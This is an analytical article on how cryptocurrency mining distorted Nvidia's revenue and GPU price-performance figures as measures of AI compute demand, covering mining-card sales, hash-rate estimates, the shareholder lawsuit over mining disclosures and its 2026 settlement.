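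A throttled card could still make money. At May 2021 rates, an RTX 3080 running at half speed earned about $6 a day, or a little over $5 after electricity. If income had stayed at that level, a miner who bought the card at the suggested price of $699 would have recovered the cost in four to five months, compared with about 15 months at the street price of $2,400. Throttling therefore deterred miners who paid street prices much more than those who could buy near the official price. It also didn't affect cards Nvidia had already sold, and mining programs later recovered part of the lost speed.

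Throughout the year, Nvidia declined to say how much mining had contributed to Gaming revenue. It called the extent "hard to determine" in May and "difficult to quantify" in August, during its *NVDA Q2 2022 Earnings Call*. In November, it said in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had no visibility into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs.

Nvidia rarely knows who ends up with its gaming chips, because it sells most of them to companies that build the finished cards and pass them on to shops. It also had commercial reasons to be vague, since investors value sales to miners less than sales to gamers. But the SEC, which had no reason to make excuses for Nvidia, accepted that the company could not track which gaming cards people bought for mining in 2017. The throttle limited what a miner could do with a card but did not help Nvidia identify the buyer.

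Even sales of mining cards, which Nvidia could count exactly, were hard to predict. In May 2021 the company forecast $400 million for the quarter to August. Sales came to $266 million, which Nvidia blamed on lower mining profits. It expected little more from these cards, and sales fell to $105 million in the next quarter and $24 million in the one after.

Ethereum's hash rate recovered from its summer low and kept rising into 2022, while sales of mining cards nearly stopped. Some of that growth came from machines that their owners had moved out of China and switched back on. The rest came from gaming cards, AMD cards or second-hand cards. An analyst who used mining-card revenue to measure miners' demand would have concluded that the boom was over while Ethereum's miners were still expanding.

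### Mining cards beside total and data-centre revenue

The table shows Nvidia's mining sales, total revenue and data-centre revenue, in millions of dollars, for the quarter to April 2018 and the four quarters of fiscal 2022. The figures for the quarter to May 2021 come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, and those for the quarter to January 2022 come from its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

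| Quarter ending | Mining sales | Total revenue | Mining as share of total | Data-centre revenue | Mining relative to data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 289 | 3,210 | 9.0% | 701 | 41% |
| May 2021 | 155 | 5,661 | 2.7% | 2,048 | 7.6% |
| August 2021 | 266 | 6,507 | 4.1% | 2,366 | 11.2% |
| October 2021 | 105 | 7,103 | 1.5% | 2,936 | 3.6% |
| January 2022 | 24 | 7,643 | 0.3% | 3,263 | 0.7% |

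The disclosed mining money mattered much more in 2018 than in 2021, even though the later boom was larger. Nvidia's other businesses had grown, and miners seem to have spent more of their money in 2021 on products that Nvidia counted in other categories.

Nvidia's undisclosed sales to miners could easily have been larger than its disclosed ones. In fiscal 2022 it sold $550 million of mining cards and $12.46 billion of gaming products. If miners bought more than about 4.4% of those gaming products by value, they spent more on gaming cards than on mining cards. If they bought 10%, total mining sales would have been $1.8 billion, or 6.7% of Nvidia's revenue. At 25%, they would have been about $3.7 billion, or 13.6%.

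These shares measure how much of Nvidia's revenue came from miners, which differs from how much Nvidia would have lost without them. Nvidia could not make enough gaming cards in 2021, so if a miner had not bought an RTX 3080, a gamer on a waiting list probably would have, and Nvidia would have booked much the same revenue. SemiAnalysis similarly argued that gamers' unmet demand would take time to satisfy even if miners left. It regarded sales of mining cards as almost entirely additional, because Nvidia made them from chips and factory capacity that the new gaming cards did not need. Mining cards were probably the smaller part of miners' spending, but they may account for most of the revenue that Nvidia gained from mining in the short run. Once the shortage ended, Nvidia could lose a sale each time a miner left.

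### Total revenue as a measure of AI demand

Total revenue is the easiest figure to find, but it was a poor measure of AI spending in 2021, mostly because it included sales to gamers. Nvidia's total for fiscal 2022 was $26.9 billion, of which $10.6 billion was data-centre revenue. Treating the total as AI spending would have overstated that spending by a factor of about 2.5. The mining cards accounted for only about 3% of the difference.

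Annual growth was less distorted. Total revenue rose 61% in fiscal 2022, or 58% without the mining cards. Data-centre revenue also rose 58%. The close match is partly luck, because Gaming revenue grew at about the same pace that year, and miners may have contributed to Gaming's growth.

Mining distorted quarterly growth more, as the next table shows. Each figure is the change from the previous quarter. Nvidia sold almost no mining cards in fiscal 2021, so the first row is calculated as if it had sold none in the earlier quarter. The last column covers Compute & Networking, one of the two accounting segments into which Nvidia also divides its revenue.

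| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Total without mining cards | Data-centre revenue | Compute & Networking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | +13% | +10% | +8% | +14% |
| August 2021 | +15% | +13% | +16% | +18% |
| October 2021 | +9% | +12% | +24% | +16% |
| January 2022 | +8% | +9% | +11% | +7% |

In the quarter to October 2021, quarterly growth in Nvidia's total revenue slowed from 15% to 9%. Excluding mining cards, it slowed only from 13% to 12%. Someone looking only at total revenue would have concluded that demand for Nvidia's chips was cooling, even though growth in data-centre sales rose from 16% to 24%.

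SemiAnalysis warned about this kind of distortion before it happened. In May 2021, Nvidia forecast that revenue would rise from $5.66 billion to about $6.30 billion in the next quarter, and that mining-card sales would rise from $155 million to $400 million. Mining cards therefore accounted for $245 million, or 38%, of the forecast growth. SemiAnalysis argued that such sales would probably be gone a year later, since Ethereum was planning to end mining and coin prices might crash.

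The warning was right about the forecast, but the quarter turned out differently. Revenue rose by $846 million, and mining cards supplied only $111 million of the increase, or 13%. Total revenue beat the forecast by about $200 million even though mining cards fell short by $134 million, so Nvidia's other sales were about $340 million above what the forecast implied. Some of that may have been miners buying gaming cards, sales of which rose by $301 million that quarter, but the amount can't be determined from Nvidia's figures. An analyst should correct a forecast separately from the result, because mining cards' share of growth was three times as large in the forecast as in the result.

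### Data-centre revenue alone

The simplest way to avoid gaming and mining cards is to use data-centre revenue and ignore the rest. The bust of 2022 gives the best test of this method. Nvidia's total revenue fell from $8.29 billion in the quarter to May 2022 to $6.70 billion in the next, a drop of 19%, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. It reached $6.05 billion in the quarter to January 2023, after Ethereum had stopped using miners. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* makes it possible to see where the fall came from:

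- Gaming fell from $3.62 billion to $1.83 billion, or by 49%.
- Data Center fell from $3.75 billion to $3.62 billion, or by less than 4%.
- Total revenue fell by 27%, and Gaming accounted for four-fifths of the loss.

Nvidia's total revenue suggested that AI demand collapsed in 2022, but its data-centre revenue suggests only a pause. Mining was not the only reason Gaming revenue fell, but measuring AI demand doesn't require knowing mining's share of the fall, because data-centre revenue leaves out both miners and gamers. Total revenue was also slow to show the recovery. In the quarter to April 2023, several months after the release of ChatGPT, it was still 13% lower than a year earlier.

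Analysts who want data-centre revenue should use Nvidia's Data Center figure rather than its Compute & Networking segment, which sounds like the same thing and is close in size in most quarters. The segment's revenue exceeded data-centre revenue by $44 million in the quarter before mining cards appeared, then by $162 million, $234 million and $75 million in the first three quarters of fiscal 2022, and was $38 million below it in the fourth. Nvidia did not state in its quarterly commentaries which segment contained the mining cards, but the gap moved with mining-card sales, which strongly suggests that it was Compute & Networking. If so, removing the cards would raise the segment's growth in the quarter to October 2021 from 16% to about 25%, close to Data Center's 24%.

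Data-centre revenue also has its own distortions. It was 79% higher in the quarter to May 2021 than a year earlier, but Nvidia attributed much of that growth to Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment that it had bought just after the earlier quarter ended. One quarter later, when both sides of the comparison included Mellanox, growth was 35%. Someone who overlooked the purchase would have thought that growth in AI demand had suddenly more than halved. Data-centre revenue also leaves out the gaming cards that AI developers buy, which have become more common in servers since 2021.

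### Whether miners bought data-centre chips

Data-centre revenue excludes mining only if miners did not buy data-centre chips, and no public figure shows whether they did. On its May 2021 call, Nvidia credited the growth in this revenue to hyperscale customers (the companies that run the largest data centres), cloud providers and internet companies, and named no miners. This is weak evidence that miners were not buying, because companies choose which customers to mention and Nvidia had good reason to mention those building AI.

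Few people would have bought an A100 mainly to mine, because it would have taken too long to pay for itself. One of Nvidia's mining cards, the CMP 170HX, used a cut-down version of the A100's chip and could do about 164 MH/s on Ethereum. Ethereum mining depends mainly on memory speed, and the A100's memory was about as fast, so an A100 should have mined at a similar rate. That was worth about $21 a day at May 2021 income. An A100 cost around $10,000 or more, so it would have needed about 16 months of peak income to pay for itself. Even if income had stayed at its peak, which it did not, a miner who bought one that month would have broken even in September 2022, just as Ethereum stopped paying miners. An RTX 3080 would have paid for itself in seven months, even at its inflated street price.

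Owners of data-centre chips could still mine with them between AI jobs, as CoreWeave did with its idle computing power. Sales of any data-centre chips to CoreWeave counted as data-centre revenue, but those chips also served AI customers, so counting them as AI compute would not have been wrong.

The CMP 170HX mining card creates a small error in the opposite direction. Nvidia built it from a chip designed for AI, but presumably reported its sales under OEM and Other because it was sold for mining. Data-centre revenue correctly left out those sales, whereas a count of AI chips based on the number of A100 dies manufactured would have included the cards.

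### The 2026 accounts

In May 2026, Nvidia stopped reporting Gaming separately and divided its revenue between Data Center and a new platform called Edge Computing, which combines PCs, game consoles, workstations, cars, robots and telecom equipment (Nvidia, 2026). The last separate figure for Gaming was $3.7 billion, for the quarter to January 2026, according to Technews.lt's *„NVIDIA“ finansinėje ataskaitoje nebeliko žaidimų padalinio, vietoj to atsirado „Edge Computing*. A surge in miners' purchases of gaming cards would now appear only as an unexplained rise in Edge Computing, mixed with sales to carmakers and telecom companies.

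The change matters less than it would have in 2021, because Nvidia's data-centre business has grown so much. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Data Center brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and Edge Computing brought in $8.2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Even if miners had bought everything in Edge Computing, their purchases would have equalled less than 8% of data-centre revenue. In fiscal 2022, the two lines that included mining sales, "Gaming" and "OEM and Other", made up 51% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's mining-card sales for that whole year equal about 0.5% of its revenue in the latest quarter.

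Nvidia's total and data-centre revenue are now growing at almost the same rate. Nvidia reported that total revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter and data-centre revenue rose 21%. Kress told investors that customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply, so neither figure measures AI demand in full. When supply limits sales, revenue mainly reflects how many chips Nvidia delivered and at what price.

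Pearl has also changed where mining money could enter Nvidia's accounts. Most Pearl miners rent cards, so their mining adds to Nvidia's sales only when rental companies buy more hardware in response. Nvidia now counts AI cloud companies' purchases for their data centres within Data Center, under AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise. That category brought in $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia does not report how much of its customers' rental income comes from miners. If coin income leads companies such as Together AI to buy more chips, the extra spending will appear in data-centre revenue, the figure analysts could use in 2021 to exclude mining.

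## Estimating miners' purchases from network hash rates

Outsiders can also use a network's hash rate to estimate how many gaming cards miners bought. Card owners publish how fast each model mines, so growth in the hash rate gives a rough count of the cards that miners added. A bank analyst applied this method to Nvidia in January 2019, and investors suing the company later relied on a similar estimate.

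### The calculation step by step

The estimate is a product of a few numbers:

R = (ΔH/h) × (1 − a − b) × s × p

R is what Nvidia earned from miners over some period, and ΔH is the growth in the network's hash rate over that period. A typical card makes h attempts per second, so ΔH/h is the number of such cards that would explain the growth. Basu's figure of 320,000 GPUs for Pearl comes from the same kind of division. The next factor removes growth that did not come from new GPUs, where a is the share from ASICs and b is the share from GPUs that miners already owned or bought second-hand. Nvidia's share of the remaining cards is s, and its revenue per card is p.

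The ASIC correction can be large because one ASIC can match the hash rate of many graphics cards. Karakostas and colleagues list the A10 EthMaster, an Ethereum ASIC, at 485 MH/s. Nvidia's midrange GTX 1060 ran at about 22.5 MH/s, so an analyst who ignored ASICs would count each EthMaster as nearly 22 graphics cards.

Cards that miners already owned are harder to exclude from the estimate. A gamer who starts mining at night adds to the hash rate without buying anything, and so does a miner who moves a card over from a smaller coin. Machines that go offline and come back cause a similar error. Measuring Ethereum's growth from its low of about 465 TH/s in July 2021 would have counted the recovery to 600 TH/s as 1.4 million new RTX 3080s, although part of it came from Chinese miners' old machines coming back online. Measuring from one peak to the next avoids this error.

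### Ethereum in the 2017–18 boom

The 2017–18 boom is the easiest to work through because the investors suing Nvidia hired Prysm Group, a consultancy specializing in blockchain economics, to estimate miners' purchases. The investors' 2020 complaint, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), gives the inputs. Ethereum's hash rate grew by 269 TH/s between May 2017 and June 2018. At 22.5 MH/s per card, that is about 12 million GTX 1060s.

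The table gives three estimates of Nvidia's revenue from those 12 million cards. The middle column uses Prysm's inputs. The high column uses the share and price from the investment bank RBC Capital Markets. The low column assumes that ASICs supplied 40% of the growth and that Nvidia and AMD each supplied half of the remaining cards. The 40% figure is the upper end of the estimate in Ethereum's proposal for a new mining algorithm.

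| | Low | Prysm's inputs | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards implied by hash-rate growth | 12.0 million | 12.0 million | 12.0 million |
| Share of growth from ASICs | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia's share of the cards | 50% | 69% | 75% |
| Nvidia cards bought by miners | 3.6 million | 8.2 million | 9.0 million |
| Nvidia's revenue per card | $150 | $150 | $220 |
| Nvidia's revenue from Ethereum miners | $0.54 billion | $1.24 billion | $1.97 billion |

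The high estimate is 3.7 times the low one, although all three start from the same hash rate and the same card. The low estimate is probably too low, because 40% is likely an overestimate. However, none of the three estimates excludes GPUs that miners already owned, because nobody has measured how many there were. If those GPUs supplied another fifth of the growth, the low estimate would fall to about $360 million.

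### The RBC and Prysm estimates

In January 2019, RBC analyst Mitch Steves estimated that Nvidia had earned $1.95 billion in revenue from miners, compared with the roughly $602 million it had acknowledged. Williams, in *NVIDIA May Have Understated Crypto Revenue By More Than A Billion Dollars*, explains that Steves used Ethereum's public hash rate and assumed Nvidia had 75% of the market. Williams dates the sales from about April 2017 to July 2018, but according to the investors' complaint, the period RBC covered began in February 2017.

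Nvidia and RBC counted different sales. Nvidia's $602 million is the sum of five quarters of mining-card sales in the OEM line, excluding all GeForce cards: $150 million, $70 million, $75 million, $289 million and $18 million. The first two are rough figures that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave on an earnings call and in an interview. Steves tried to count all the Nvidia cards that miners had bought, so his total would have been higher even if Nvidia's figures for mining cards were exact.

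Prysm's economists, Cathy Barrera and Stephanie Hurder, looked at Zcash and Monero as well as Ethereum. Zcash's growth implied 2.4 million cards and Monero's 2.5 million, which brought the total to 16.9 million. They attributed 69% of these to Nvidia at $150 each, which gave $1.728 billion for May 2017 to July 2018. They then subtracted the $602 million and estimated that Nvidia had earned the remaining $1.126 billion from miners and reported it as Gaming revenue.

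They described their choices as cautious, and several were. They measured growth from peak to peak, ignored cards that replaced worn-out ones, and counted only the three largest coins. They also priced all the cards as GTX 1060s, which gave the most hash rate per dollar and therefore the lowest revenue estimate.

| | Nvidia | RBC | Prysm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales counted | Mining cards only | All Nvidia cards bought by miners | All Nvidia cards bought by miners |
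| Nvidia's share | – | 75% | 69% |
| Revenue per card | – | $220 | $150 |
| Cards from all makers | – | About 11.8 million (implied) | 16.9 million |
| Total | $602 million | $1.95 billion | $1.73 billion |

The two outside estimates are only 13% apart, and the complaint presents RBC's as support for Prysm's. They agree partly by coincidence, because RBC's lower card count happened to offset its higher price. Applying RBC's market share and price to Prysm's 16.9 million cards would give about $2.8 billion. RBC's estimate was $1.95 billion, so it must have counted about 30% fewer cards than Prysm, even though it covered a longer period.

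Steves also checked his result against AMD, which had blamed part of a forecast fall in revenue on lost mining sales. According to Williams, Steves inferred that AMD had earned about $234 million from miners in the first quarter of 2018, while AMD's executives had put the figure at roughly $165 million. If Nvidia outsold AMD by 69 to 31, the executives' figure implies about $367 million for Nvidia. Prysm's estimate for Nvidia's nearest quarter, February to April 2018, is $364 million. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the quarters differ by a month and the 69% is a share of cards, not dollars. For the following quarter, the same calculation gives $234 million for Nvidia, against Prysm's $175 million.

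### Counting shipments instead of hash rate

Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics-card market, uses models to estimate how many of the boards that manufacturers shipped went to miners. Because the estimate starts from shipments, it cannot exceed the number of cards made, and it does not count ASICs or old gaming cards as new sales. The method is weakest at identifying who bought the cards. The firm's models are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot change one input and see how the total changes.

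Peddie's figure for all of 2017 was 2.23 million boards. Prysm's quarterly revenue figures imply about 11.5 million cards between May 2017 and January 2018, five times as many in nine months. Prysm nevertheless took its 69% figure for Nvidia's share of mining sales from Peddie's firm, which had estimated 69.4% for the third quarter of 2017 and 68.6% for the fourth.

Peddie's count looks too low. The investors obtained slides from a study of the Chinese market that Nvidia's head of gaming had commissioned in August 2017. According to the complaint, the study put sales of GeForce cards to Chinese miners at 1.5 million in the first eight months of that year and Nvidia's share of mining sales in China at more than 70%. If so, Chinese miners bought about 2 million cards from all makers by the end of August, nearly as many as Peddie counted worldwide for the whole year.

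The study also suggests that Prysm's count may be too high. According to the complaint, China accounted for more than half of Nvidia's business, so doubling the Chinese figure gives at most 3 million GeForce cards worldwide in those eight months. Prysm's estimate implies about 6 million in the nine months from May. Mining grew quickly at the end of 2017, which explains some of the difference, but Nvidia's forecast for China was only 2 million cards a year.

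During the next boom, Peddie's firm estimated that miners bought about 700,000 midrange and high-end boards, worth around $500 million, in the first quarter of 2021. If all had been RTX 3080s, they would have added about 66 TH/s, roughly a tenth of Ethereum's hash rate that May.

### The investors' lawsuit

Nvidia's share price fell by 28.5% over two trading days in November 2018, after the company reported that unsold gaming cards had piled up when miners stopped buying. Investors sued, and a Swedish fund manager and a Dutch pension fund came to lead the case. They argued that Nvidia had hidden its dependence on miners by pointing to the mining cards in its OEM line while miners were buying GeForce cards in bulk.

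One of the disputed statements dates from August 2017, when a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether mining explained why Nvidia's revenue had beaten its forecast. Huang put sales of mining cards at about $150 million and said these cards served "the large majority of the cryptocurrency demand", with small miners buying GeForce cards "here and there".

Whether that was true depends on the hash-rate estimate. Prysm put miners' total spending on Nvidia products that quarter at $349 million, so mining cards made up only 43% of it. If Nvidia had half the mining market instead of 69%, the total would fall to $253 million and mining cards' share would rise to 59%. For February to April 2018, even Prysm's figures put mining cards at 79% of miners' spending.

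American law requires investors who allege securities fraud to state specific facts in their complaint before they can demand a company's internal documents. The investors suing Nvidia had accounts from former employees and the slides about China, but their worldwide figure came from Prysm. In March 2021 the district court in California dismissed the complaint for the second time because it did not adequately show that Nvidia's executives knew their statements were misleading or were reckless about it.

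In August 2023 the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived the claims against Nvidia and Huang but upheld the dismissal of those against two other executives. Judge Sanchez dissented. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2023), he objected that the allegation of $1.126 billion in hidden sales came entirely from an outside expert who had relied on generic market research and questionable assumptions. He wrote that the court had never let an expert without personal knowledge of the facts be the main source of such an allegation.

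The Supreme Court agreed in June 2024 to hear Nvidia's appeal. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, described the complaint as resting on an expert's analysis of public mining data rather than on internal documents. The Digital Chamber (2024), a cryptocurrency trade group, sided with Nvidia and called the expert's assumptions about the industry unsupported. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on 11 December 2024 without deciding whether such an estimate is enough, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stood.

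Judge Gilliam let the investors proceed as a class in March 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026), he rebuked them for repeatedly quoting Huang as having claimed the "vast" majority of mining demand, when he had settled on "large". The Ninth Circuit refused to hear an appeal on 26 May, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026). In its defence, Nvidia argued that the market already knew about miners' purchases from analysts' published estimates, according to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia Signs $290 Million Shareholder Settlement Over Crypto Mining Demand Disclosures*.

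On 24 November 2026 the two sides filed a settlement of $290 million, most of which Nvidia's insurers will pay, according to The Block's *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over crypto mining disclosures* (2026). Nvidia and Huang deny wrongdoing. The court still has to approve the deal, and Kasanmascheff gives 4 February 2027 as the hearing date. If the court approves it, no jury will weigh Prysm's estimate against Nvidia's internal sales data. The size of the settlement doesn't show whether Prysm's estimate is accurate, because it reflects shareholders' losses and the risks of a trial.

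### Which inputs move the answer

The formula multiplies its inputs together, so a 10% change in any of them changes the answer by about 10%, and the least certain inputs matter most. Published values for Nvidia's share range from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5, and those for revenue per card range from $150 to $220, a factor of nearly 1.5. Attributing 40% of the growth to ASICs instead of none changes the result by a factor of 1.7. If two analysts differ by a third on each of four inputs, always in the same direction, their results differ by more than a factor of three.

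Williams argued for a lower Nvidia share because AMD's Radeon cards gave miners more hash rate per dollar, and Nvidia's cards ran short only after shops had sold out of Radeons. He calculated that with an even split, RBC's method would still leave about $700 million undisclosed. Prysm's 69% came mainly from estimates for the second half of 2017, so it may be too high for the early months, when miners could still find AMD cards.

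Nvidia's revenue per card is less certain than either estimate suggests. Prysm started from the $200 retail price of the cheapest GTX 1060 and removed a 33% retail markup to get $150. But that $150 also has to cover the circuit board, the cooler and the card maker's profit, so Nvidia probably received less. If it received $100, Prysm's total falls by a third, to $1.15 billion. Prysm's price looks too high only in this respect, although miners who bought more expensive cards would raise the average.

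The choice of typical card affects the estimated number of cards more than the estimated revenue. Karakostas and colleagues list a machine with eight GTX 1080 Ti cards that mined at 370 MH/s, or about 46 MH/s per card. Using that card instead of the GTX 1060 would halve the estimated number of cards, but each one cost more than twice as much. Someone counting GPUs to measure computing capacity therefore needs an accurate h, while someone estimating revenue needs only an accurate ratio p/h, the dollars Nvidia earned per unit of hash rate.

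Prysm assumed that none of the three networks used ASICs, which is doubtful. Monero's hash rate grew by 990 MH/s during the boom. By January 2019 it was 339 MH/s, according to Karakostas and colleagues, so it had fallen by about two-thirds or more, compared with about a third or more for Ethereum. Monero's developers often changed its algorithm to keep specialized hardware out. Part of its larger drop may have come from ASICs that could no longer mine the coin, which Prysm would have counted as graphics cards. The changes may also have lowered GPUs' hash rates. But Monero accounted for only 15% of the cards in Prysm's estimate, so excluding it entirely would still leave a total of nearly $1.5 billion.

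The investors cared most about the hidden part of mining revenue, which is the estimated total minus the $602 million Nvidia had disclosed. Because the disclosed amount is fixed, the hidden part is even more sensitive to these inputs than the total. When Williams cut Nvidia's share from 75% to 50%, RBC's total fell by a third but the hidden part fell by about half. Under more sceptical assumptions, with a 50% share, $100 per card and 30% of growth from ASICs or old GPUs, Prysm's method would give $585 million, slightly less than Nvidia had disclosed, leaving no hidden revenue.

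The hash rate alone cannot rule that out, but other evidence does. Nvidia's own study found GeForce sales to miners in China worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in August 2018 Huang conceded that "a great deal" of miners had probably bought GeForce cards. Morgan Stanley's analysts, quoted in the complaint, used unsold stock to estimate that Gaming had peaked at $1.7 billion a quarter when demand without mining was closer to $1.5 billion. The gap of about $200 million a quarter is close to Prysm's average of $225 million.

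The complaint also cites a former marketing executive who said that Nvidia's usage data showed more than 60% of GeForce sales going to miners. Sixty percent of $1.5 billion in quarterly Gaming revenue would be $900 million, four times Prysm's figure. Gaming revenue also included console chips, so the real gap is smaller, but the two estimates still cannot both be right. Prysm's agrees better with what AMD reported and with the size of the slump when miners left.

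### Correcting Nvidia's growth with these estimates

For a single quarter, the choice of estimate may make little difference to a reader who wants to remove mining from Nvidia's sales. Prysm's estimate raises mining's share of revenue in the quarter to April 2018 from 9.0% to 11.3%. The growth rate is much less stable. Nvidia's revenue rose 10% from the previous quarter, which puts the earlier total at about $2.92 billion. The complaint lists mining figures for both quarters:

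| Mining sales removed | Quarter to January 2018 | Quarter to April 2018 | Growth without mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% |
| Nvidia's disclosed mining cards | $75 million | $289 million | 3% |
| Prysm's estimate | $541 million | $364 million | 20% |

The two corrections have opposite effects. Nvidia's disclosures suggest that miners supplied most of the quarter's growth, whereas Prysm's figures suggest that miners were already cutting back and that other customers' spending grew twice as fast as the total. Prysm's estimates of when miners bought cards are also less reliable than its overall total, because a card bought in December may not start mining until February. Data-centre revenue is a better basis for estimating growth in AI demand.

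The complaint gives some support to the assumption that miners bought few data-centre chips in that boom. A former Nvidia product director recalled that groups of miners came to the company's headquarters about twice a month to buy gaming cards in bulk. Product managers tried to sell them professional cards such as the Tesla, Nvidia's data-centre line at the time, but the miners refused once they heard the price.

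## Mining booms and the long-run price of GPU computing

Unlike sales figures, which measure total spending on chips, price-performance measures how much computing each dollar buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. A mining boom that raises card prices for a year or two can distort a price-performance trend fitted over a decade or more. The size of the error depends on which price the forecaster uses and where the boom falls in the data.

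### Why forecasts use price-performance

The computation that goes into training an AI model is roughly a product of three numbers:

computation = dollars spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of use

According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), FLOP/s per dollar determines how much computing power a given investment buys. Ajeya Cotra used this measure in the 2020 biological anchors report, which forecast when developers could afford to train highly capable AI. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Cotra assumed that FLOP/s per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025, although it had doubled only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018. Over ten years, doubling every 2.5 years gives 16 times as much computing per dollar, while doubling every 3.5 years gives about seven times as much.

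Spending has recently grown faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, shows that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which accounts for about a quarter of the growth in computation on a logarithmic scale. A small error in the price trend therefore has little effect on next year's forecast of computation. Such an error matters more over decades, because spending cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year.

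A mining boom affects street prices directly. At the RTX 3080's average resale price in the summer of 2021, a dollar bought less than half as many FLOP/s as at the release price. A series of release prices counts each card once, at the maker's suggested price on launch day, so miners' later bidding cannot change that figure. A boom can still affect the series indirectly if the maker sees buyers paying far more than the suggested price and charges more for the next generation.

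### AI Impacts' test with street prices

The first direct test of mining's effect on the trend was AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collected 38,138 street prices for 352 GPUs, covering 2011 to early 2020. The prices came from Passmark, a hardware-testing site that appears to take them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. The group adjusted the prices for inflation and divided them by each card's theoretical peak speed.

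AI Impacts wanted to know what a buyer looking for cheap computing could get at any given time. It split the data into short periods, removed the cheapest 5% of prices in each so that one-off bargains would not count, and kept the lowest price per FLOP/s that remained. It then fitted an exponential trend to those minimums. The study used three measures of speed:

- single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers
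- half precision, which uses 16-bit numbers and is accurate enough for much AI work
- half-precision fused multiply-add, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, as it does over and over in matrix multiplication

Each period was ten days long for single precision and 30 days long for half precision, for which AI Impacts had far fewer prices.

AI Impacts found a visible rise in price per FLOP/s in 2017. It attributed the rise to miners because the timing matched and it had seen the same rise in other analyses, but it did not test other explanations. To see how much the rise affected the long-run trend, it refitted the trend using only pre-2017 data. The table shows how many years a tenfold fall in price would take under each trend.

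| Measure of speed | Release prices | Street prices, all data | Street prices before 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 | 16 |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | – |

AI Impacts concluded that trends in the price of GPU computing before the mining boom were similar to the overall trends, so mining did not explain the overall trends. It preferred street prices to release prices as a guide to what people paid.

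Mining also explains little of the gap between the trends in release prices and street prices. Over 2011–2019 alone, release prices per FLOP/s fell at a rate of tenfold every 13.5 years, compared with every 17 years for street prices. But the street-price trend was already tenfold every 16 years before the boom. More of the gap probably arises because street prices started lower and so had less far to fall. In early 2011, the cheapest street price per FLOP/s was about a quarter below the cheapest release price, because older cards had already become cheaper. AMD's Radeon HD 5850, for example, launched at $259 and sold for about $185 that March.

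The mining boom may also have affected release prices. AI Impacts found no card with a release price below the 2017 low of $0.03 per billion single-precision FLOP/s, even after offering a $20 reward to anyone who could name one. Makers may have raised their suggested prices after seeing what miners would pay. But release prices had also stalled between early 2009 and 2011, when GPU mining was new or did not yet exist, so the later stall is weak evidence that mining raised them.

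### How a temporary mark-up changes a fitted trend

A simple example shows how large the effect of a boom could be. Suppose the price of computing falls 13% a year, or tenfold every 16.5 years. Miners raise every price by 50% from the start of 2017 to the middle of 2018, and then prices return to the old path. The boom doesn't change the technology, so a perfect method would still find a tenfold fall every 16.5 years.

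A forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price. Each price affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the middle of the data, so prices near either end count most and prices in the middle hardly count. If the data cover T years evenly, and a mark-up of u lasts d years with its midpoint c years after the middle of the data, the fitted line falls more slowly than the true trend by

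b = 12 × d × c × ln(1 + u) / T³

per year. For data from 2011 to 2019, T is 9, d is 1.5 and c is 2.25, so b is 0.0225. The logarithm of the true price falls by 0.139 a year, and the fitted line falls by only 0.117. Dividing the logarithm of 10, about 2.303, by 0.117 gives a tenfold time of nearly 20 years.

The next table repeats the calculation for other periods, assuming that no other boom occurs.

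| Data used for the fit | Fitted fall per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| True trend, no boom | 13.0% | 16.5 years |
| 2011 to 2019 | 11.0% | 19.7 years |
| 2011 to mid-2018 | 8.4% | 26.4 years |
| 2017 to 2025 | 16.2% | 13.0 years |

The error in the fitted price trend is largest when the data end during the boom, because the inflated prices are then all at the end of the line and make the decline look slower. If the data begin with the boom, prices seem to fall faster. A boom exactly in the middle would raise the whole line without changing its slope.

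Under the true trend, a developer with a fixed budget can buy 4.0 times as much computing after ten years. The fit over 2011–2019 predicts 3.2 times as much, and the fit that ends in mid-2018 predicts 2.4 times.

A crash after the boom partly corrects the error because it lowers prices late in the data, where they have the most influence on the fit. If used cards pushed prices 20% below the old path for the year after mid-2018, the fit over 2011–2019 would show prices falling tenfold in about 18 years instead of nearly 20.

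### Whether AI Impacts' conclusion holds

The conclusion mostly holds for single precision. AI Impacts' estimate rose only from 16 to 17 years when the group added the boom and its aftermath, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years for the longer period. On the same dates, a 50% mark-up would have lengthened a 16-year trend to about 19 years. A rise to 17 years corresponds to a mark-up of only about 16% lasting a year and a half.

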